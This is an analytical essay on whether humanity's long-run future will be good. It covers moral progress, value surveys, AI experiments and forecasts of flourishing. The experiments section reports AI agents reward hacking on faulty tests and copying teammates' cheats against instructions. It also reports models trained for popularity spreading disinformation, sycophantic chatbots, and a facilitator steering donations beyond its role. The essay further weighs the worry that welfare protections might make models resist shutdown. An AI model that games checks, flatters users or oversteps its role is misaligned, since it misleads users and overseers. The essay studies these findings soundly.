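Some groups have never been able to use these methods. Chickens can't strike, people who haven't been born can't vote, and a digital mind may be unable to refuse an order or even say that it wants to. Its owner might have trained it to say that it is content. Anthis expects the far future to contain many small, strange minds with no political power, and we can infer little from most past progress about how people would treat them.

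But self-interest can't explain everything. Most of the British people who signed petitions against slavery and gave up sugar had never met a slave and stood to gain nothing. Ending this profitable trade was also expensive. Taxpayers paid £20 million in compensation, which outrageously went to the slave owners. Children have never had a vote or a union, yet most countries have restricted child labour and outlawed the worst cruelty towards them. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, long before most British men could vote. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016.

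These cases show that people will sometimes protect those who can do nothing for them, although children have parents who love them. They also show that people have usually been willing to give up little to do so. Most of the farm animals that benefit from welfare laws still live on factory farms, and the number of farm animals kept growing year after year despite the cattle law and the cage ban.

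Sympathy for animals hasn't ended factory farming, but it could end without many people changing their values if meat from plants or cultured cells becomes cheaper and tastier than meat from animals. Anthis accepts that technological progress may well end it. Engines similarly freed millions of horses from hard labour in the early 20th century because tractors were cheaper to run, and few farmers bought them out of concern for the horses.

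Wealth also helps animals, because poor people can rarely afford to turn down cheap food for an animal's sake, and rich countries have the money to develop alternatives. But wealth also made it possible for billions of people to eat meat every day. It created the problem decades before it offered a solution, and any count of the total suffering has to include those decades. If the same thing happened with digital minds, the decades before a solution could include far more minds than all the chickens that have ever lived.

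The horse example is also a limited guide to digital minds. Replacing horses with engines ended well because engines can't feel anything, but nobody is sure whether an AI that replaces a worker can suffer. The cheapest way of farming chickens turned out to be cruel. This one case shows that people may carry on for decades with a practice that harms animals, but it isn't enough to show that the cheapest way of using other minds will usually be bad for them.

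### Are people's values moving closer together?

If humanity had been gradually agreeing on better values, that would be a reason to expect further progress. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, is the best evidence on this, and its findings are mixed. Forty of its questions appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022. Among the 76 countries that took part more than once, national average answers moved further apart on 27 of those questions.

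The gap grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, such as whether homosexuality, divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The spread between countries on homosexuality more than doubled. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its most recent, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

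Rising wealth doesn't seem to move every society's values in the same direction. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Values have become more alike among neighbouring countries while diverging between regions, and countries with similar religions tend to have similar values.

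This is evidence against the idea that trade, television and rising incomes will lead everyone to adopt Western liberal values. It doesn't show that the world is becoming less tolerant, because countries can grow further apart while moving in the same direction. Hong Kong, for example, moved in the same direction as Canada, but more slowly. In Asia and Africa as a whole, answers to the most divisive questions stayed roughly level. Most of the divergence had happened by the fifth of the seven rounds, and it has slowed since.

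The people surveyed did not have wise advisers or centuries to think, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would believe after long reflection. But the answers are some evidence of the values people will start with if AI soon makes it possible to fix values in place. Anyone forming a world government in the 2030s, or bargaining over distant galaxies, would have to deal with people who disagree more about obedience and divorce than their parents did.

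### Progress by whose standards?

So far we have treated abolition and votes for women as progress, but we judge them by values that the same history gave us. Anthis points out that many people in the past would have been quite unhappy with how morality changed after they died. A devout medieval villager might see a modern European city, with its empty churches and easy divorces, as a moral disaster.

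Forethought's random-walk model of reflection also shows why this is troubling. Suppose a society's moral views wander in the same way, with no tendency to improve, and each year's change has a variance of σ². Someone alive in year T compares their views with the views people held in some earlier year t. The expected squared distance between them is

σ² × (T − t).

This shrinks steadily as t approaches T. So people from long ago look badly mistaken, recent generations look nearly right, and morality seems to have been improving up to the present. Every generation would get the same impression, even though nothing was improving. The feeling that we have made moral progress is therefore weak evidence that we have.

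One way to avoid judging the past by our own values is to look at what the people affected wanted at the time. Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and begged for their freedom, so the claim that abolition helped them doesn't depend on our values. Parents in every century have wanted their children to live. By this test, better health, less poverty and the abolition of slavery clearly count as improvements. Changes in attitudes to sex or religious duty are harder to judge, because people on each side thought the other side's way of life was bad for everyone, including those who chose it.

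Factory farming does badly on the same test, as far as anyone can apply it to animals. They can't tell us what they think of their cages, but they struggle, flee and avoid whatever hurts them. So the strongest evidence for both pessimism and optimism holds up even if we doubt our own values. That evidence doesn't show whether anyone is getting closer to the best feasible future, because people can want freedom and food without knowing how best to use the resources of a galaxy.

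### How far the trend reaches

The history of poverty shows the risk of extrapolating from past trends. The global rate of extreme poverty fell for decades mainly because countries such as China and South Korea grew quickly. Those countries have now almost eliminated extreme poverty, so they can't reduce the world total much further. Over half of the people who are still extremely poor live in countries where poverty has risen in the past ten years. Mahler calculates that if every country stays on its present path, the global rate will climb from about 10% today to about 15% in 2050.

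Moral progress may work in the same way. If it came mostly from groups that could organise, it would have been rapid while such groups still lacked rights and would slow down once the remaining victims were animals and digital minds. Progress so far would look the same whether concern for others was spreading without limit or only to those who could demand it. The best evidence for distinguishing these possibilities comes from groups that can't demand concern, and the evidence on farmed animals is mostly discouraging.

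AI could also remove some of the conditions behind the trend, such as rulers' dependence on their people and the fact that rulers eventually die. A world government could remove another, since separate countries have been able to try reforms, such as votes for women, and show others that they worked. But wise advisers and great wealth could help the trend continue by making cruel practices easier to recognise and cheaper to give up.

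Anthis argues that the better we understand what drove the historical trends, the less weight we should give the trends themselves. This applies equally to optimists and pessimists. Neither two centuries of longer lives nor sixty years of growing animal slaughter can show how a civilisation of digital minds would treat those minds. But the record does show that people sometimes give up a wrong that profits them, and that a society can become richer, freer and more humane towards its own members while inflicting suffering on tens of billions of animals a year.

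## Experiments and usage data: what people and AI systems do today

Several arguments about the long run depend on claims about behaviour that researchers can test now, although no experiment can show what people will do with a galaxy. For example, researchers can test whether rewarding AI systems for winning makes them less honest, whether people hand over decisions they would rather make themselves, and whether AI advisers help people who disagree or only flatter them.

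Each study tests only one step in a long argument. Most last minutes or hours, involve small stakes, and use models that are now outdated. Some also record AI systems breaking their instructions. Because this is a failure of alignment, it is better evidence of how hard alignment is to maintain than of what a world with aligned AI would be like.

### Training AI to win an audience

According to the models of competition, whatever wins will spread, even if nobody wants it to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small version of this with two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model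 on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

Training made the models more popular but usually made their messages more harmful. The table shows how much of their output contained each kind of harmful content before and after training with the second method.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama | Average change | Average change with another audience |
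|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |

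The averages cover both models and both training methods. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by facts such as age and income instead of short biographies.

The paper's most striking number is a 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate. With the second audience, only populism and misleading sales claims rose by more than 10% on average. The sales result is shaky for Llama because in two of three runs, El and Zou's detector flagged exactly the same share of its pitches before and after training. Whether populism counts as a harm is also debatable, since some candidates sincerely hold populist views.

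The gains in popularity seem more solid. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. A company that looked only at sales would keep the trained model and might never notice a few extra false claims per thousand pitches. Competition could make AI systems less honest in this way without anyone choosing it. But no companies competed in the experiment, and the simulated customers couldn't return a disappointing product or warn their friends. Rules can also help. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, though they found no comparable block on sales or social media.

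### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread by imitation, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing each design and its predictions in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly.

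Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who hadn't).

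Some teams started cheating with no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without the sentence or any earlier work to look at. Telling agents what counted as success was therefore enough to make many of them ignore an instruction about how to behave.

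Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Honest agents could greatly reduce the spread of cheating by speaking up early. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

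These results support the worry, shared by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI systems that behave well alone may not behave well together. They provide much less evidence about selection, because no cheater multiplied faster than an honest agent. The first 14 experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and only programming problems that an honest agent could never pass. In most cases Vaid planted the first cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, and if so, developers can do something about the problem.

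### What people hand over to chatbots

People could lose influence through many small choices to let AI decide. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product.

On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows whether that happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, or the user let it make moral judgements or decisions across much of their life. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of the ratings checked against a human's were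 within one level.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that carried this risk. Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Risk also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

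To see how this had changed, Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose during that time, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't explain all of the increase. However, the people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

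Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values. But users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its models to earn thumbs up might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one of the scoring models that companies use in training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged risky answers.

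This is some evidence that people will willingly give up decisions and enjoy doing so. It is weak evidence of gradual disempowerment, which concerns influence over the economy and the state, because we can learn little about either from a chat about a boyfriend. People can also rely on a tool without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost anything important.

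The conversations are also relevant to the hope that people will defer to wise advisers about ethics. Users who handed moral judgements to Claude nearly always asked for a verdict, often on a partner or relative, and rarely argued with the answer. So some people are already willing to defer on moral questions. But in these cases Claude was often too ready to judge people after hearing only one side.

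### Do AI advisers flatter people into extremes?

Aligned AI advisers could tell people only what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel.

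An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes one of these experiments, in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

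Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and after talking to one instructed to flatter them more. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning before they talked to a chatbot or decided alone.

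The ordinary chatbot favored the user's initial leaning, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Extra flattery weakened the effect, but even then the chatbot left people no further apart than if they had decided alone.

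They think people partly discount the flattery and still pick up useful facts. This fits the results, including the larger effect among frequent AI users, who may know what to expect. This may not work as well in a quarrel, where the chatbot has heard only one side and there is no fact to look up.

The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want, since people preferred the flattering chatbot in one and the less flattering one in the other. But Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as flattering as the average model on the market, so people may like flattery up to roughly that level and dislike anything more. If so, companies have little reason to increase flattery or get rid of it.

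### Winning arguments by saying more

An AI adviser used to persuade people may be harder to discount than one that flatters them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

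The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than coached debaters.

More information can help people think, but a side can also win an argument by producing more than anyone has time to check. The AI argued for whatever position the researchers gave it, so changing people's minds didn't show that the position was right. In the long run, a group with much better AI could therefore persuade people to adopt its values whether or not those values were good. However, the experiments all used text, and listeners usually heard from only one side. If everyone had a capable AI adviser, the persuaders' effects might cancel out.

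### Closer agreement or better reasons

AI can also mediate group discussions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can justify political decisions. One language model drafts statements that a group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the best draft, and the system revises it.

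In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer and less biased. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), over 56% preferred the AI's version. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the system first gave majority and minority opinions their proper weight, but gave too much weight to minority opinions after the round of criticism.

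None of this shows that people had better reasons for what they believed. A group can agree because it has found the best argument, or because the statement is vague enough for everyone to accept. The questions had no agreed answers to check the statements against. Some critics also object to the goal of consensus, because a system built to produce it may hide disagreements that people ought to argue through.

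Later studies separate the two results. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had groups choose among candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. This is evidence of better decisions, but each AI condition had only 46 groups, and the increase in the odds of choosing correctly could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to more than sixfold.

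*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement when groups divided money between charities, perhaps because the groups already agreed about most of it. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Some facilitators also changed where the money went, and one based on Google's Gemini 2.5 moved it towards an animal welfare charity. Even if that was an improvement, the facilitator's job was to help the group discuss its choice.

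In *Agora* (2026), students used AI characters to practise writing statements that many people could support. Students with the full tool wrote better statements than a comparison group, but the comparison group could match them on predicted support by revising. So a statement can gain support without getting better. In bargaining over the future, a mediator rewarded for agreement may similarly settle for an outcome everyone can tolerate, even if it misses most of the possible value.

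AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group before and after members talked. The gap narrowed with or without the AI, but it narrowed most for those who had used it. The AI didn't change the overall direction in which opinions moved, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of manipulation. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued their own side against an AI moved towards the other side on that topic, but their views on three other issues didn't change.

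AI can help people agree on a particular question and sometimes answer it better. It is much harder to tell whether AI can help people with different basic values come to share a moral view, and an hour of discussion about public policy can hardly show that.

### The dispute over protecting AI models

The pessimists' worry about digital minds depends partly on what companies do while nobody knows whether AI can suffer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, which took effect on 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Swearing at Claude in frustration, writing dark fiction and doing research are still allowed. Anthropic enforces the ban with a feature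 from August 2025 that lets some models end a conversation as a last resort. It hasn't published how often they use it.

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that the rule might protect the model, keep the user from forming bad habits, or protect people the user meets later. Someone who is sure that Claude feels nothing could still support the rule for the sake of the user or those other people.

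Days before the announcement, a project called the AI Torture Chamber went viral. It strengthened patterns linked to pain inside a small open model, Qwen3-4B, until the model wrote that it was broken and might not be able to handle it. Many people demanded an end to the project, which suggests that Altman was too quick to assume that people don't care much about machines. The model's words are poor evidence that it suffered, because amplifying a pattern linked to pain could produce talk of pain whether or not the model feels anything.

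Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. If he is right, AI systems have no welfare to protect. In a 2025 essay, he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous.

Another worry is that protecting models might lead them to put weight on their own interests and resist being switched off, whether or not they are conscious. But if models do have experiences, training them never to speak up for themselves would remove one of the few ways to find out that something was wrong. The worry also applies more to some protections than others. Telling users not to be cruel needn't involve teaching Claude that its welfare comes first, although training a model to leave abusive conversations comes closer to doing so.

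Others, including Harkness (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, object that the ban encourages people to see software as a person. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher, put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15% in 2025, and that a later Claude model gave itself a 15–20% chance. The model's own figure is weak evidence, since its training shapes what it says about itself.

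One leading company has adopted a small protection and a senior figure at another thinks such protections are a mistake, so the dispute is far from settled. The ban requires Anthropic to give up very little. It doesn't limit how many copies of Claude the company runs, what work they do or when it deletes them. As with the early laws against cruelty to animals, we can't tell from such a rule whether anyone would accept one that required them to give up much more.

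### Which premises the findings bear on

| Pessimistic premise | Finding | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for an audience rewards dishonesty | El and Zou: training to win raised misleading sales claims | Weak support |
| AI systems that behave well alone may behave badly together | Vaid: agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat | Support |
| People will willingly hand over judgement | Sharma and colleagues: users liked risky conversations | Weak support |
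| Better AI lets a group win arguments regardless of merit | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI beat elite debaters | Support |
| AI advisers will make people more extreme | Conlon and Schwardmann: choices converged and accuracy rose | Against, though Cheng and colleagues found harm in personal quarrels |
| Nothing can stop bad behaviour from spreading | Vaid: early warnings worked and one model never cheated | Against |
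| AI won't help people reason together | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*: more groups chose correctly | Against |
| People won't come to share the right values | Tessler and colleagues: groups became less divided | Neither |
| People are losing more control over time | Sharma and colleagues: risky conversations rose among those users rated | Neither, because the raters may have changed |
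| Companies will ignore the interests of digital minds | Anthropic's ban and Suleyman's objection | Neither |

Most of the findings that support pessimism concern the claim that nobody will steer the future. Several come from AI systems that broke their instructions, and someone who expects alignment to be solved can reasonably give those less weight. The findings about deference and persuasion are harder to discount, because a perfectly obedient AI could still flatter its user or win votes for its owner.

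## Surveys and estimates: how good do people expect the future to be?

In several surveys, researchers have asked whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity. They have rarely asked how good the future will be if AI is aligned and humanity survives, so most numerical estimates on that question come from a few individuals, who admit that they are guessing.

### What AI researchers expect

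*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of people at two AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to neutral, 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which the survey described as existential catastrophe. The most cited researchers gave 60% to the two good outcomes, compared with 41% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

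On average, respondents put 18% on existential catastrophe and 13% on a future that is bad on balance without one. If no catastrophe occurs, that implies about a one-in-six chance (13 out of 82) of a bad future. This is only a rough answer to the pessimists' question, because respondents were not told to assume that AI does what people intend.

A decade later, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put nearly the same question to a much larger sample. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked the researchers to assume that unaided machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how good or bad this would be for humanity "in the long run". Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability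 was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. In a similar survey in 2016, the median for an extremely good outcome was 20%.

Respondents gave similar probabilities when asked directly about extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were of this kind. If so, respondents gave little weight to futures that turn out terribly even though people keep control.

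The wording also makes these surveys a poor test of the claim that the future will fall short. The only example of an extremely good outcome was "rapid growth in human flourishing". A common-sense utopia would easily qualify, but on a fussy moral view it could miss nearly all the possible value. Because the question was about humanity, someone who expected happy people served by miserable digital minds could also have called that outcome extremely good. A researcher could therefore be certain of an extremely good outcome and still agree with MacAskill, or even with people who expect more suffering than happiness.

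Grace and colleagues also asked about half of the respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about AI making economic inequality worse. Both could happen even if AI is perfectly aligned. But the answers don't show whether people were concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely or because it would be terrible.

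Results also depend heavily on who is asked. Three quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while only 38% of Grace's researchers gave them at least 10%. Epoch AI describes its sample as typical of people who work on AI safety, and many of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI researchers in general are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Neither group has special expertise in what makes a civilisation valuable.

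Grace ran the survey again in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the results were still to come in October 2025.

### Forecasts of a richer world

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. In spring 2026, it asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive effect. About two thirds of both the experts and the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

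That question covered one country for two decades and included all the ways AI might go wrong. The institute's next relevant survey, in June and July 2026, came closer to the situation the pessimists have in mind, because it asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these medians for the experts:

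| | Recent figure | With slow AI progress | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

With rapid progress, they also expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice as fast as in recent decades. These forecasts are much less dramatic than those of Amodei, who imagines people living to about 150, but the changes would still be enormous improvements.

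Even so, the forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely rise. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed, and none was above 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had moved the average much. Some thought most people would not share in the new wealth, or would lose their sense of purpose.

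These forecasts are some evidence that experts don't expect wealth alone to make people blissful. They are weaker evidence that life won't improve, because the survey asks people to rate their lives on a scale from the worst to the best possible for them. If a cure for cancer changes what people consider possible, they may live much better and still rate their lives a 5. The forecasts also stop in 2040 and cover only humans.

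*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, surveyed 67 experts from fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds with subjective experience are possible in principle, and a 50% chance that one will have been created by 2050. The experts expected rapid growth after the first, with digital minds possibly having as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within about five years. They had no settled view on whether those minds would be well off. If they are right about the numbers, surveys that cover only effects on humanity could soon leave out most of those affected.

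### Personal estimates

MacAskill has repeatedly estimated how much of its potential the future would achieve if we survive, which is the question that concerns the pessimists. In 2022 his expected figure was less than 1%. He later raised it to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. His main reasons for expecting so little, which he and Moorhouse give in their essays, are that a near-best future is a narrow target, few people will aim at it, and bargaining will recover only part of the loss. His estimate rose about tenfold in three years, although nobody learned much about the far future in that time, which suggests that it could easily move by that much again.

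An expected value of 10% can also reflect very different views. You might expect every future to achieve about 10% of what is possible. You might expect a 10% chance of a perfect future and nothing of value otherwise. Or you might think that half of all futures would achieve 30% of what is possible and the other half would score −10%. Only the third view gives a reason to worry about survival itself, because it implies an even chance that survival leads to something worse than extinction.

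Anthis (2022) asked whether it would be good on balance for humanity to survive and settle space. Anthis listed arguments on both sides, gave each a weight, and combined the weights in several ways. The arguments for optimism included past progress, the benefits of cooperation, and people's growing ability to get what they want. The arguments for pessimism included humanity's treatment of animals, the use of suffering as a threat, and the likelihood that many future minds won't be able to protect themselves. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative, and 30% weakly positive. Anthis concluded that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive".

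Those percentages describe how often different ways of adding up the same person's weights gave each result, so they don't mean there is a 70% chance of a bad future. Several of the arguments overlap, as Anthis acknowledges. For instance, past progress happened partly because people got better at achieving what they wanted, so someone who gives full weight to both factors counts some of the evidence twice.

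Estimates vary enormously even for extinction, which sounds like a much clearer question. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was an online debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future. Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%, because some AI would probably survive almost any disaster. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought the risk was about 90% without a global moratorium. They disagreed about how dangerous AI is and about what counts as extinction, since Colbourn doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally.

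### Survival against flourishing

MacAskill uses estimates like these to compare two kinds of work. Let S be the chance that we survive this century, and F the expected value of the future if we do. Since failing to survive has a value of about 0, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if we survive would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

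S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.2 points | 79.2 points | 396 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points | 1 |

In the supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell consider ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settle on about 100. For survival, MacAskill's summary of the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, cites a 4% risk of extinction this century from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes.

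The argument works for nearly everyone who thinks doom is very likely, although MacAskill says it doesn't. The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F, so someone who thinks a surviving civilisation will achieve a tenth of its potential would have to put the risk of not surviving above 90% before survival became the larger problem. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that even when most of the value depends on surviving, you can't rank projects only by how much they raise the chance of survival, because they may also affect how good the future is if we survive.

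MacAskill and Trammell define a failure to survive as any event that all but guarantees a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear moral view, a happy civilisation that could never leave our solar system would be far below that threshold, so their model would count even a permanent common-sense utopia there as a failure to survive.

A more serious weakness is that the 36 reflects how large the two problems are, but not how much of each anyone can solve. It compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. The ratio stays the same if you compare removing 1% of the risk to survival with removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing, but a group that could do the first in ten years might not be able to do the second in a hundred. If the group could remove either 1% of the risk or 0.01% of the shortfall, working on survival would add 0.02 points and working on flourishing only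 0.0072.

MacAskill and Trammell try to fill this gap with two more guesses. They think flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, so the first people to work on it may find easy wins, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, and that these factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this leaves the factor of 100 from the size of the problem, so an extra hour of work on flourishing would do about 100 times as much good as an extra hour on survival. But they evidently don't trust the multiplication very far, and they rightly conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark".

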